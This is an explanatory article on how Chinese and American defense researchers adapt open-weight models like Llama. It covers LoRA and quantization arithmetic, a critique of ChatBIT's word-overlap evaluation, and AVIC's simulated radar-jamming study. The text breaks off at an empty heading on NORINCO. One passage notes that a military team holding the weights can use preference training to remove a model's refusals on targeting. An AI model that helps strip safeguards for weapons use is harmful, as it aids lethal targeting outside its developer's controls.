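# Military adaptation of open-weight language models by Chinese and American defense researchers

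## Open-weight models and how they are adapted

The developer of an open-weight language model publishes the trained model itself, so anyone can download it, change it and run it on their own computers. Companies release such models mainly for civilian programmers and researchers, but armed forces can download them too. This became a public controversy in late 2024, when it emerged that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, had built a military chatbot, ChatBIT, on Llama, the open-weight model family of the American company Meta. Days later, Meta opened Llama to American defense agencies and contractors. People have since disputed how far anyone can keep civilian model releases separate from military capability. The answer depends largely on what a download contains and how much work it takes to change the model.

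### What the developer gives away

A language model is a mathematical function that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine which output follows from which input. During training, a program makes a prediction, measures the error, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many times. The first and longest round, pretraining, takes the most computation. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced Meta's first Llama models, reports that training the version with 13 billion weights took a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and 135,168 hours of work by GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation. A single GPU would have needed more than 15 years. The resulting weights fit in a file of about 26 gigabytes, and anyone who has the file can use the model without repeating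 the training.

The developer of a closed model keeps the model file and sells access through an app or an interface that other programs can send requests to. It can log or refuse requests and cut off customers. A developer that releases an open-weight model gives up these controls. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes a range from models only the developer can reach to models anyone may download under varying terms. It notes that no central source fully tracks where open models end up, because people can run them on any sufficiently powerful machine. Download counts are the usual substitute, but they don't show who is using a model or for what.

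Meta describes Llama as "open source", but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of that term for software, rejects the description. In *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, the Initiative objected that Llama 2's licence discriminates against persons, groups or fields of endeavour, which an open-source licence may not do. It repeated the objection for Llama 3 in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, adding that the newer terms exclude people in the European Union. The Initiative's *Open Source AI Definition 1.0* also requires developers to supply the model's parameters, the code for preparing the data and training the model, any training data they can legally share, and a detailed description of the rest. Meta does not supply all of these, and Llama 2 was among the models that failed when volunteers tested the definition. Meyer (2024), in *Meta's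 military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, identified the undisclosed training data and the ban on military use as the main points of dispute.

The ban on military use is thus one reason Llama does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition. A developer that wanted to meet it would have to let any military use its model. Some Chinese developers have come close to doing so. Meinhardt and colleagues note that Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek's R1, both from 2025, carry standard software licences that allow broad use, modification and redistribution. For someone who only wants to retrain a model, access to the weights matters far more than whether the model counts as open source.

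### From base model to military assistant

An adaptation project usually has about six steps, though teams skip some and reorder others.

The team first chooses a base model based on its size, languages and licence, and on the hardware available. In *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, a survey of Chinese papers for the Jamestown Foundation, Cheung (2024) found that researchers were unhappy with Llama because its training data contained little military material and too little Chinese. The second complaint is plausible, since Touvron and colleagues had filtered non-English pages out of the web crawl that made up 67% of their data, and their Wikipedia portion covered 20 languages, all in Latin or Cyrillic script.

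Next the team assembles domain data to fill such gaps. Cheung lists records of military dialogue, text from classified documents, live operational data and feedback from personnel. Cheung cites an article on policing for this list, so the list is better evidence of what Chinese writers propose than of what the PLA has collected. The dataset need not be large. In *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) got a better chatbot from 9,000 good examples, a number that a small office could write, than from 450,000 less suitable ones.

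Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on this smaller dataset. Each example pairs a request x with a desired answer y. The training program adjusts the weights to make these answers more likely, by lowering the average of −log p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability the model assigns to y given x.

Preference training refines the result. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second model learns to score answers as those people would, and the first model trains to score well. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, write the goal as maximising

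E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(q ‖ p₀)

Here R is the score, p₀ is the model before this step and q is the model after it. KL measures how far q has drifted from p₀, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. Direct preference optimization, a related method that takes less compute, does without the scoring model and trains on pairs of better and worse answers. According to Cheung, Chinese teams have used both methods. Commercial developers rely on this kind of training to make a model refuse dangerous requests. A military team that has the weights can train the model on its own preferences, rewarding answers about targeting that the civilian version would have refused to give.

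The fifth step, quantization, compresses the model by storing each weight less precisely. The program splits the weights into small blocks, divides each block by its largest absolute value, and rounds every result to one of a few fixed levels. It keeps the rounded numbers and one scaling constant per block. The usual format uses sixteen bits per weight, while four-bit quantization uses four, which allow sixteen levels. The blocks have to be small because a single extreme value in a large block would cause many other weights to round to the same few levels.

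Finally, the team installs the model on a private network and adds an interface, user accounts and often a search tool for documents. The team can complete all six steps without the original developer's help or knowledge.

### The arithmetic of LoRA

Fine-tuning used to require a lot of GPU memory because the training program had to store much more than the weights. For each weight, it also stored the direction of the latest correction and running averages of earlier ones. Dettmers and colleagues put the requirement for a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights at more than 780 gigabytes, or 12 bytes per weight. At that rate, the 13-billion version would need about 156 gigabytes, enough to fill two of the large GPUs Meta trained it on.

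Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, removes most of this burden. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, worked from the hypothesis that the change a model undergoes in fine-tuning is much simpler than the model itself. Take a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns. Ordinary fine-tuning may alter every entry. LoRA freezes W and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds:

W′ = W + BA

B is a d × r matrix, and A is an r × k matrix. The rank r is far smaller than d or k, so adding BA can change W in only r independent directions. In practice, a constant multiplies BA. B starts at zero, so training starts from the unaltered base model.

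The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA has 40 layers and a width of 5,120. So does its Llama 2 successor, according to *Is Bigger and Deeper Always Better?* (2023), and the sums below hold for both. One square matrix in such a model has 5,120 × 5,120 = 26,214,400 entries. At rank 8, B and A have 40,960 entries each, 81,920 together. If the team adapts two matrices in every layer, it trains

2 × 40 × 81,920 = 6,553,600 parameters,

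or 0.05% of the total. At 16 bits each they fit in a file of 13 megabytes.

This is a minimal setup. The two matrices would typically be the query and value matrices of the attention mechanism, the part of the model that relates words to one another across a text. Dettmers and colleagues could not match full fine-tuning that way and had to put adapters on every linear layer. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports the same weakness in newer Llama and Qwen models. With adapters on every linear layer, LoRA equalled full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets but fell behind once the data outgrew the adapter's capacity. Even this fuller version, at rank 8, adds only about 31 million parameters to the 13-billion-parameter model, or 0.24%.

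After training, the team can add BA to W, and the merged model runs exactly as fast as the original. It can also keep the adapter as a separate file. Hu and colleagues calculated that a hundred adapted versions of GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model, would take up 354 gigabytes stored this way, against 35 terabytes as full copies. A separate file also lets a defense institute keep everything military about the model in a few megabytes that never have to leave the building. The other 26 gigabytes are publicly available.

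The memory a model's weights take up depends on their number and precision. At 16 bits, 13 billion weights take 13 billion × 2 bytes = 26 gigabytes, and at 4 bits they take 6.5 gigabytes. Running the model takes somewhat more, because the computation also uses memory; Dettmers and colleagues list their 4-bit chatbot of this size at 10 gigabytes. Training needs still more. *FinLoRA* (2024), a study of language models for finance, measured this for Llama 3 8B, a somewhat smaller model, and the results are in the last column of the table.

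| Bits per weight | 13-billion model, weights only | Rank-8 LoRA training of Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 26 GB | 30.9 GB |
| 8 | 13 GB | 11.4 GB |
| 4 | 6.5 GB | 8.3 GB |

An ordinary gaming computer can handle the bottom row. QLoRA, the method of Dettmers and colleagues, compresses the frozen base model to 4 bits and then trains a LoRA adapter on it. They tuned a 33-billion-parameter model on one consumer GPU in under 12 hours, and a 65-billion-parameter model on one professional GPU in 24. Pretraining the larger model took Meta just over a million GPU-hours, more than 40,000 times as much. A university department, a contractor or a single army institute can therefore adapt such a model, though very few organisations can pretrain one. The gap is narrower for the newest models, some of which exceed a trillion parameters and would need about 500 gigabytes even at 4 bits. Adapting those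 takes a rack of servers, which is within a defense ministry's budget but beyond most hobbyists'.

### What fine-tuning can and cannot add

Fine-tuning is good at changing how a model uses the abilities it already has, such as what vocabulary it uses, how it formats reports and which kinds of request it handles well. Researchers disagree about whether it can give a model new abilities. A useful test, from Li and Liu, is to check what the base model can produce in a realistic number of attempts. If it writes a sound supply plan once in fifty tries and training raises that to nine in ten, the training has drawn out an existing ability. If the base model fails in all of many thousands of tries and the tuned model succeeds, the training has created a new one. A benchmark score alone is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

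Several recent studies doubt that short training after pretraining adds much new ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) makes the strongest claim, that pretraining limits what any later training can achieve. According to *Physics of Language Models* (2026), LoRA cannot change a model enough to teach it a genuinely different skill, and full fine-tuning can do so only if it runs about as long as pretraining did. Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, found evidence to the contrary. They rewrote expert solutions step by step into wording to which the base model assigned higher probability, keeping only versions that remained correct. Fine-tuning on these solutions did more than sharpen what the base model already did. Li and Liu also allow that examples from a stronger model can teach a student model behaviour it would not have reached alone, which helps explain why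 Chinese defense developers are interested in training on the outputs of closed American models.

The ceiling is probably less firm than the strongest claim implies. But Karan and colleagues needed expert solutions and a careful procedure to exceed it, and this work gives no reason to think that a few thousand military dialogues would turn a weak reasoner into a strong one. Most of what a military chatbot can do comes from its civilian base model, and the easiest way to improve the chatbot is to build it on a better civilian release.

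*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) showed that models learn unfamiliar facts slowly during fine-tuning and, once they have learned them, make more false statements about other things. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained models on 8,000 facts the models already knew and 8,000 they did not, then tested them on other known facts. Accuracy peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the models learned the new facts. It held steady when the new facts were left out. Adding a penalty for drifting from the model's earlier outputs cut the drop to about 2 points; with LoRA, the drop was much larger.

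Two further results from Kaplan and colleagues matter for military use, though their main experiments used a small model. First, new names that resembled familiar ones caused the harm, while even a million random identifiers caused almost none. Weapons and units often have names that resemble one another. Second, when the researchers updated only the attention layers, the model learned the question-and-answer task but almost none of the new facts. An attention-only adapter like the one worked out above would probably teach a model to sound like a staff officer but add little of the knowledge a staff officer has.

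To supply facts, many builders leave the weights unchanged and use retrieval. A program cuts the documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, the program converts it in the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and adds them to the model's prompt along with the question. The model then answers from those passages. Staff can update such a system by adding or deleting a document, check an answer against its source, and limit which users can search which files. However, the model may guess if the search misses the right passage, and retrieved text will not improve poor reasoning. Retrieval works well with fine-tuning, so a system may use a LoRA adapter for language and format and a document store for content.

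### Military institutions and offline use

In China the organisations that want such systems are mostly state bodies. The PLA answers to the Communist Party, and its leading research body is the Academy of Military Science (AMS). The PLA gets its weapons largely from state-owned conglomerates, including China Electronics Technology Group (CETC, radar and electronics), the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC, aircraft) and NORINCO (land weapons), which is under American sanctions. Cheung found people at AMS and all three companies writing about language models. The party's policy of military-civil fusion pushes universities, private firms and the armed forces to share research, staff and suppliers. A civilian laboratory may download a model for research and then write a paper with AMS officers, so one can tell little about a model's eventual use from the name of the institution that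 downloaded it.

Armed forces of any country have reasons to prefer a model they can run themselves, the most obvious being secrecy. A company that receives a question on its server learns what the questioner is working on, and rules on classified material generally forbid sending the documents. Militaries therefore keep sensitive systems air-gapped, with no connection to outside networks. Connections also fail in war, through jamming, damage or distance. Cheung reports that PLA experts give priority to lightweight models that can work at the front without distant servers, and 4-bit compression is useful for this purpose. Militaries also have reason to worry about depending on a supplier that runs the service, because it can change or withdraw the model or raise the price.

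A closed model can also be installed on an isolated network, but only if its developer or a licensed host agrees to install it. American agencies can negotiate such an agreement. The PLA could hardly expect one from an American company, but it can install an open-weight model without the developer's cooperation.

A user who runs a model offline gets no automatic updates and has to find and fix faults alone. The developer receives no logs from an air-gapped machine, so it has to learn from other sources whether anyone there is breaking its acceptable use policy, the list of forbidden uses in the licence. ChatBIT, for example, became known because its makers described it in a journal.

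## ChatBIT, the PLA-linked chatbot built on Llama

ChatBIT became known outside China on 1 November 2024, when the news agency Reuters ran *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, by Pomfret and Pang, and the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, published Cheung's survey. Pomfret and Pang quoted Cheung, and both reports relied on the same Chinese journal article, which had been in print since June, so they are not independent discoveries.

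That article is *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024). The seven-page paper appeared in that year's third issue of *National Defense Technology* (国防科技), a journal of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. "Open-source" in the title refers to intelligence drawn from publicly available material, such as news reports, technical journals and social media, not to software.

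### The authors and their institutions

Three of the six authors, Zhang Huaping, Li Chunjin and Li Yugang, listed the Beijing Institute of Technology (BIT) as their affiliation. Wei Shunping was at Minzu University of China, a Beijing university founded to educate ethnic minorities. The other two worked for the PLA's research academy, AMS. Geng Guotong was at its Military Science Information Research Center, and Li Weiwei was at its National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology, which works on new technologies such as AI.

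The lead author, Huaping Zhang, specializes in language processing. According to *Huaping Zhang*, a staff profile from Beijing Institute of Technology (BIT), Zhang heads a laboratory there and founded ICTCLAS, a well-known program for splitting Chinese text into words, which are written without spaces between them. In *Artificial Eyes*, a study of Chinese military intelligence for the security company Recorded Future, Haver (2025) classifies both universities as civilian. That label fits BIT only loosely, because it is one of the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities with long-standing ties to the arms industry. The only funding listed in the article's record is a grant from the municipal Beijing Natural Science Foundation.

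The name ChatBIT is older than the military article. In November 2023 five computer scientists at BIT, including Li Chunjin and Zhang Huaping, published *Evaluation on ChatGPT for Chinese Language Understanding*, a test of ChatGPT on 11 Chinese datasets. They found that it did well at summaries and reading comprehension but often got facts wrong when it had to answer from memory. The paper ends with a short progress report on "our ChatBIT". None of the five was an AMS researcher. The 2023 and 2024 systems may share only a name, but the university laboratory seems to have already had a chatbot project when it began writing about military uses with AMS staff.

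Haver describes a November 2023 article in which researchers at the AMS information centre listed obstacles to using generative AI for intelligence on foreign defense technology, including a lack of language models designed for the purpose and a shortage of suitable text to train them on. ChatBIT looks like a small attempt to address both. But in a February 2024 article, the centre's staff warned that the weaknesses of ChatGPT-like tools could have catastrophic consequences inside a command system.

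### The model and its data

Zhang and colleagues judged that the language models then in use hallucinated, or stated falsehoods fluently, too badly for direct use in military open-source intelligence. To address this, they assembled about 100,000 dialogue records and used them to fine-tune a model they call LLaMA-13B for conversation and question answering on military subjects. Cheung, citing their article, says they used LoRA. Reuters describes the researchers as "incorporating their own parameters", which fits that account.

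Reuters called the data "military dialogue records". According to the paper's abstract, the researchers collected these records online. They were probably questions and answers about military topics, not the transcripts of officers talking to one another that the phrase could suggest, though the abstract does not describe their contents. Nothing in the abstract points to classified or operational data, so a civilian team with the same interests could have built much the same dataset.

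Fine-tuning is a doubtful remedy for hallucination. Kaplan and colleagues found that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can itself cause hallucination, and 100,000 Chinese military dialogues would have contained many facts unfamiliar to a model with little military knowledge and little Chinese. ChatBIT may still have hallucinated less than its base model, but finding out would require checking its answers for false statements.

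The researchers initially intended ChatBIT to help gather and process intelligence and answer questions about it. After technical refinement, they wrote, they would explore using it for strategic planning, simulation training and command decision-making. Cheung reports a bolder claim, that ChatBIT's performance showed it was ready for military question answering, situational analysis and operational support. The team tested only its ability to answer questions about published material, which is much easier than advising a commander.

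### What the evaluation measured

Zhang and colleagues compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, an American chatbot also fine-tuned from Llama. ChatBIT scored higher on all four of their measures, by 2.39 points on BLEU, 3.21 on ROUGE-1, 2.26 on ROUGE-2 and 1.59 on ROUGE-L. They concluded that it gives more accurate and reliable information. The scores cannot support that conclusion, because all four measure how much an answer's wording overlaps with a prewritten reference answer.

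BLEU comes from research on machine translation. It counts how many of the words in the model's answer also occur in the reference, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the answer that match the reference, p₂ the share of two-word runs, and so on. BP is a penalty that lowers the score of answers shorter than the reference. ROUGE, which comes from research on automatic summaries, measures how much of the reference appears in the answer. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs. ROUGE-L is the length of the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps, divided by the length of the reference.

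Suppose the question is how far a missile can fly, and the reference answer is "The missile has a range of 300 kilometres". One model's answer is "The missile has a range of 900 kilometres". Seven of its eight words match the reference, as do five of its seven pairs of adjacent words, four of its six three-word sequences and three of its five four-word sequences. These fractions multiply to 1/4, and the fourth root of 1/4 is 0.707, or 70.7 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. A second model's answer, "It can strike targets up to 300 km", shares only the number 300 with the reference, so none of its word pairs match.

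| Answer | Correct? | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The missile has a range of 900 kilometres" | No | 70.7 | 87.5 | 71.4 | 87.5 |
| "It can strike targets up to 300 km" | Yes | 0 | 12.5 | 0 | 12.5 |

The false answer scores much higher on every measure, yet an analyst who relied on it would think the missile could reach three times as far as it can. A lead of two or three points is small compared with the difference a change of phrasing can make. On ROUGE-1, 3.2 points means about three more matching words per hundred in the reference. Word overlap and accuracy may still correlate somewhat over many questions, since a model that knows the subject will tend to use the right terms.

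The comparison with Vicuna also favored ChatBIT. ChatBIT had just been trained on dialogues about military subjects, and if the reference answers resembled those dialogues in length and phrasing, style alone would have increased its overlap with them. Vicuna had no such training, and the Llama models underlying both had been trained on little Chinese text. A Chinese model of similar size would have been a more demanding comparison, but the abstract mentions only Vicuna. It gives the differences between scores without the scores themselves, and a rise from 5 to 8 would mean something quite different from a rise from 40 to 43. Scores for Chinese text also depend on the software, because a program that compares single characters will find more matches than one that compares whole words.

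The article also includes two sample questions, which Cheung describes. One was about the United States Army Research Laboratory. ChatBIT gave a full and accurate account of the laboratory's work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna got the answer wrong. This question does compare the two models' accuracy, though the information is easy to find on the public internet. The other was about "combat power contribution rate and combat effectiveness correlation", terms used in evaluating weapons systems. ChatBIT answered in depth and Vicuna superficially, but one would expect depth from a model trained on this vocabulary, and a long answer can still be wrong. The researchers also chose both examples, which show that ChatBIT could sometimes perform well but not how often it failed.

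### Where the "90%" came from

Nobody had measured ChatBIT against GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. Many readers nevertheless believed it was about 90% as good, a claim that Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta's open-source Llama model* made in its headline. The 90% figure described Vicuna, the chatbot that ChatBIT beat.

It goes back to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the blog post of 30 March 2023 that introduced the Vicuna chatbot. LMSYS had GPT-4 grade answers from several chatbots, including the ordinary ChatGPT of early 2023, and reported that Vicuna reached more than 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and of Google's Bard. A note to the figure called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and said that more rigorous work was needed.

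By November 2024, GPT-4, which had graded Vicuna's answers, had become the standard of comparison. Cheung wrote that Vicuna had "allegedly" achieved roughly 90% of GPT-4's performance, and cited the blog post. Pomfret and Pang wrote that ChatBIT had outperformed some models that were roughly 90% as capable as "ChatGPT-4". Both sentences give the figure for ChatBIT's competitors, but a reader could easily apply it to ChatBIT itself or conclude that ChatBIT must be better than 90%. The second conclusion does not follow either, because the two tests measured different things. LMSYS had GPT-4 grade general conversation, while Zhang and colleagues counted shared words in answers about military subjects.

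### Which Llama it was

Reports differ on ChatBIT's base model. Meta released the original LLaMA in February 2023 and Llama 2 in July, and both came in a 13-billion-parameter version. Zhang and colleagues write "LLaMA-13B" in both their Chinese and English abstracts. Haver, who cites their article directly, writes "Llama 13B".

Newspapers printed the Reuters story in at least three versions. The copy in Pakistan Today refers to "an earlier Llama 13B" model. The Japan Times and Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024) have "earlier Llama 2 13B", followed by a clause about Meta that breaks off in the middle. In South Africa's Daily Maverick, Pomfret and Pang's sentence is complete and refers to the Llama 2 13B model "that Meta released in February 2023". Meta released no Llama 2 model that month. An editor probably added the "2", and someone later supplied the release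 date of the original LLaMA. GZERO Media repeated the wrong date, and RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), a commentary from a Singapore institute, still gave the base model as Llama 2 the following July.

Cheung's account has the same contradiction. It links the 13-billion-parameter model to Llama 2, but the trillion tokens of training data it describes and the February 2023 paper it cites, by Touvron and colleagues, both belong to the original Llama.

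The base was therefore very probably the original LLaMA, since Meta stopped capitalizing the name that way with Llama 2. Some doubt remains because researchers often kept writing "LLaMA" for the whole family. The comparison with Vicuna does not settle the question. The first Vicuna was built on the original LLaMA, but LMSYS moved to Llama 2 with version 1.5 in August 2023, and the abstract does not give the version that the team tested.

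Which Llama model ChatBIT was built on hardly matters for its abilities, since both candidates were small and old by late 2024, but it matters more for the licence. Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Reuters, which had asked about ChatBIT, that any PLA use of Meta's models was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Reuters described Meta's terms as banning military uses and requiring services with more than 700 million users to ask for a licence. According to Fortune (2023), the 700-million-user rule arrived with Llama 2. The licence that Meta (2023) issued for Llama 2 on 18 July 2023 also binds anyone who uses any part of the model, whether or not they click to accept.

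If ChatBIT's makers used Llama 2, they broke terms that plainly applied to them. The original LLaMA had a separate licence for non-commercial research, and Meta gave the weights only to people who applied. Copies leaked online within days. A team that downloaded a leaked copy would have had no agreement with Meta, which would have had to rely on whatever rights it held in the weights. Nobody has established how the ChatBIT team got its copy.

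### How much it mattered

Cheung told Reuters that this was the first "substantial evidence" of PLA experts "systematically researching" open-source language models, especially Meta's, and trying to use them for military purposes. The ChatBIT article is good evidence of an attempt at military use, because two named AMS researchers described what their model was for and how they built it. One article can't show that the research was systematic, but Cheung had more evidence, including a study of radar jamming with Llama 2 from the aircraft maker AVIC. Haver's later findings also support the claim, showing that by the end of 2024 several PLA bodies had filed patent applications for intelligence tools that mentioned Llama models, usually alongside Chinese ones.

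The evidence on ChatBIT does not support the conclusion in Cheung's Jamestown article that such adaptations are improving China's defense capabilities. ChatBIT scored slightly higher than a year-old chatbot on word overlap, which shows only that its team could carry out a standard procedure that a great many students could also carry out by 2024.

Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, made a similar point about the data. She called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of tokens used to train most models, and wondered what the researchers had achieved in terms of different capabilities. The comparison is a little unfair because it sets a fine-tuning dataset against pretraining data. Even if the records averaged 500 tokens each, they would come to only 0.005% of the trillion tokens used to train the original LLaMA, but fine-tuning datasets are tiny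 by that standard. ChatBIT's was a respectable size for fine-tuning. Vicuna's makers used fewer records, 70,000 conversations according to The Decoder, and LMSYS put the cost of training it at around $300.

Pineau's question about capabilities is harder to answer. The original LLaMA had little ability for fine-tuning to draw out. The low cost also supports the doubt, because a project that needs only a few hundred dollars of computing is weak evidence that the PLA took it seriously.

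Meta responded that the alleged role of a "single, and outdated" version of an American model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI. The model was outdated, since Meta had released Llama 3.2 five weeks earlier, but it was not the only one in use, as the same Reuters story mentioned AVIC's work with Llama 2. *China's Military Is Using Meta's AI. So What?* (2024), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, partly supported Meta's claim of irrelevance. It called Llama 13B "not particularly powerful" and noted that a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V2.5, already rivalled the much larger Llama 3 70B on most benchmarks. The PLA could already do without Meta's old models, or soon would be able to.

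But the post reached the opposite conclusion about policy, because Meta had committed to releasing larger and better models. A future model might be dangerous in itself, with serious uses in cyberattacks or biological weapons, and the PLA could download it just as easily. This seems the better reading of the episode. ChatBIT did the United States very little harm, but Meta's argument that the model was old holds only as long as Chinese researchers choose old models. Nothing in the release process would have stopped them from choosing the newest. The argument also depends on American open models being clearly ahead of Chinese ones, which was already uncertain in 2024.

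William Hannas, lead analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubted that anyone could keep China "out of the cookie jar" because the best Chinese and American AI scientists collaborate too much for China to be shut out of new developments. The centre had counted 370 Chinese institutions whose researchers had published on general AI. His argument is about knowledge, which spreads through people and papers, but a company can publish a method without releasing the model's weights, as the makers of closed models do. Hannas may well be right that China would build capable models anyway, but withholding a particular model's weights would not be pointless even then.

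### Whether anyone used it

No public evidence shows that the PLA put ChatBIT into service. Pomfret and Pang wrote that the researchers had not said whether it was in use, and Reuters could not confirm its capabilities or computing power. China's defense ministry, the institutions and the researchers did not reply to questions. The Foundation for American Innovation still wrote that the PLA had "deployed" a Llama-derived model at least five months before Meta gave American forces permission to use Llama. That five-month period starts with the journal article, which describes an experiment.

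Other work from the AMS information centre suggests that its staff were still experimenting. In the same issue of the journal, Wu, Guo and Hou (2024) judged in *The impact of multi-modal large language models on open-source audio-visual information research* that models able to handle images and sound were still some way from direct use in their work. ChatBIT is a different kind of model, but Wu, Guo and Hou belonged to the same centre as Geng Guotong.

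Geng kept working on the problem. Haver found a patent application from December 2024, six weeks after the Reuters story, that lists him as the first inventor. It proposes fine-tuning a general model to turn English-language websites into short news briefs in Chinese, and states that general models lack the understanding and judgment that military open-source intelligence requires. The application lists Llama as one possible base, along with the European-led BLOOM and three Chinese model families (ChatGLM, Qwen and Baichuan). Haver concluded in June 2025 that the PLA was probably beginning to use generative AI for intelligence, and that it was unclear how far it would go.

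## Llama in Chinese studies of radar jamming, simulated forces and policing

ChatBIT answered typed questions, but the other Chinese work with Llama that became widely known in November 2024 gave the model different tasks. Aircraft engineers had it help a simulated aircraft jam enemy radar, researchers at an arms company proposed that it direct the computer-controlled troops in training simulations, and police researchers wanted it to read and sort reports. Cheung described all three but gave a measured result only for the jamming study. No public evidence shows that any of these systems went into service.

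### Radar jamming in simulated air combat

Peng Haojie, Zhang Wengyu, Chen Ruihai and Zhang Qiyue published the jamming study in the *Journal of Detection & Control* in October 2024. It was a joint project of Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an and the Chengdu Aircraft Design Institute, according to The Decoder's *Chinese researchers experiment with LLMs to control military drones*, which relays a South China Morning Post report. The institute, part of the state aircraft company AVIC, designed China's J-20 stealth fighter.

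A radar finds aircraft by sending out radio waves and detecting the echoes. An aircraft can defend itself by hiding its echo in noise or by sending back false echoes that look like other aircraft. A person or program has to choose a method and keep adjusting it as the radar and its operators react.

The researchers divided this work between two programs. In Cheung's account, Llama 2 works at the strategic level and sets the parameters for disrupting the enemy radar, while a reinforcement-learning agent makes the moment-to-moment adjustments. The agent learns by trial and error in a simulator, where it receives a numerical reward after each action and gradually comes to favour actions that lead to higher totals. According to The Decoder, the system reduces the drone's sensor data to numbers and then puts the numbers into words, because a language model works with text. The system then translates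 the model's decision into commands for the jammer.

The division makes sense because air combat involves an enormous number of possible situations, which an agent with no prior knowledge has to learn to handle by trial and error. Two of the researchers had already worked on this problem. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Framework in Geographic Coordination for Air Combat Tactical Pursuit*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) found that training could fail to settle on a good way to pursue another aircraft, and got better results by turning the three-dimensional task into two-dimensional ones. Their abstract mentions no language model, so the idea of working in levels came before the use of Llama, which could add general knowledge about radar and jamming that an agent would be slow to learn on its own.

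The Decoder reports that the system can adapt up to ten times a second. The agent probably makes most of those adjustments, because a language model writes its answers one token at a time and is slower.

It is less clear whether Llama would have to be on the aircraft. The study's title refers to optimising the training of jamming strategies, and Pomfret and Pang quote a similar phrase. Llama may have served mainly to guide the agent during training, so the aircraft could carry the agent alone. But in The Decoder's account, the language model's decisions become commands to the jammer, which would require a computer on board or a reliable link to one elsewhere. EurAsian Times' *China’s J-20 Mighty Dragon’s Designer Unveils “ChatGPT Military”*, another article drawing on the South China Morning Post, lists chip production, miniaturization and security among the remaining obstacles.

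### What a gain of 25 to 31% measures

In one simulation, Cheung reports, adding Llama 2 raised the agent's reward score by about 25 to 31%. A reinforcement-learning agent tries to maximise a total of the form

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the first action, r₂ the reward for the second, and so on. The discount γ is usually a little below 1, so later rewards count for slightly less. The researchers write the rules that determine each reward, and a percentage gain means little to anyone who does not know those rules.

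Suppose an agent earns 10 points each time it breaks a radar's lock on the aircraft and loses 1 point for each wasted action. Without discounting, an agent that breaks five locks and wastes ten actions scores 40, while one that breaks five locks and wastes no actions scores 50. The second score is 25% higher, although both agents broke the same number of locks. If the rules also award 60 points for finishing the exercise, the scores become 100 and 110, and the same improvement in behaviour raises the score by only 10%.

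Cheung describes the AVIC result as a combination of more successful jamming and fewer ineffective actions. Without separate figures for the two, readers cannot tell how much better protected the simulated aircraft was.

The Decoder and EurAsian Times also report that the system outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning and skilled human operators, but neither gives the number of participants or the test conditions. EurAsian Times reports that human operators make one or two decisions a second, so the system may have won partly on speed. Speed could be an advantage in combat, but it would not show that Llama's tactics were better.

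A larger problem is that a simulated radar behaves as its programmers decided it should. Armed forces keep the details of their real radars secret, and their operators can change how they use them once they notice jamming. An agent may learn to exploit a weakness that exists only in the simulator. *Frequency Point Game Environment for UAVs via Expert Knowledge* (2026), a comparable Chinese study, used a language model to plan flight paths for the opposing drones in a simulated contest over radio frequencies. The model tended to score higher than drones on fixed paths, but the paper explicitly limits its findings to the simulator and does not present them as general claims about real-world jamming.

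EurAsian Times described the AVIC study as the first publicly disclosed case of language models being integrated directly into weapons, but noted that the research was still experimental. The published accounts describe no test on a real aircraft. The study is evidence that AVIC was interested in the method and could make it work in a simulator.

*The J-36's Designers Have a Warning About AI* (MiGFlug, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Zhang Xianzhe, an engineer at the same Chengdu institute, warned that language models can invent aircraft specifications and get radar ranges and frequency bands wrong. Antipov (2026) writes in *Галлюцинации ИИ добрались до военной авиации* ("AI hallucinations have reached military aviation") that such errors are hard to spot because the numbers can be plausible and the technical terms correct. One proposed remedy is to connect the models to verified military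 databases. Having people check every fact instead would use up much of the time the models save.

Zhang's warning about intelligence analysis and aircraft design also applies to jamming. If Llama's description of a radar were wrong, the lower-level agent could become very good at carrying out a plan that doesn't fit the real radar.

### Computer-generated forces at NORINCO

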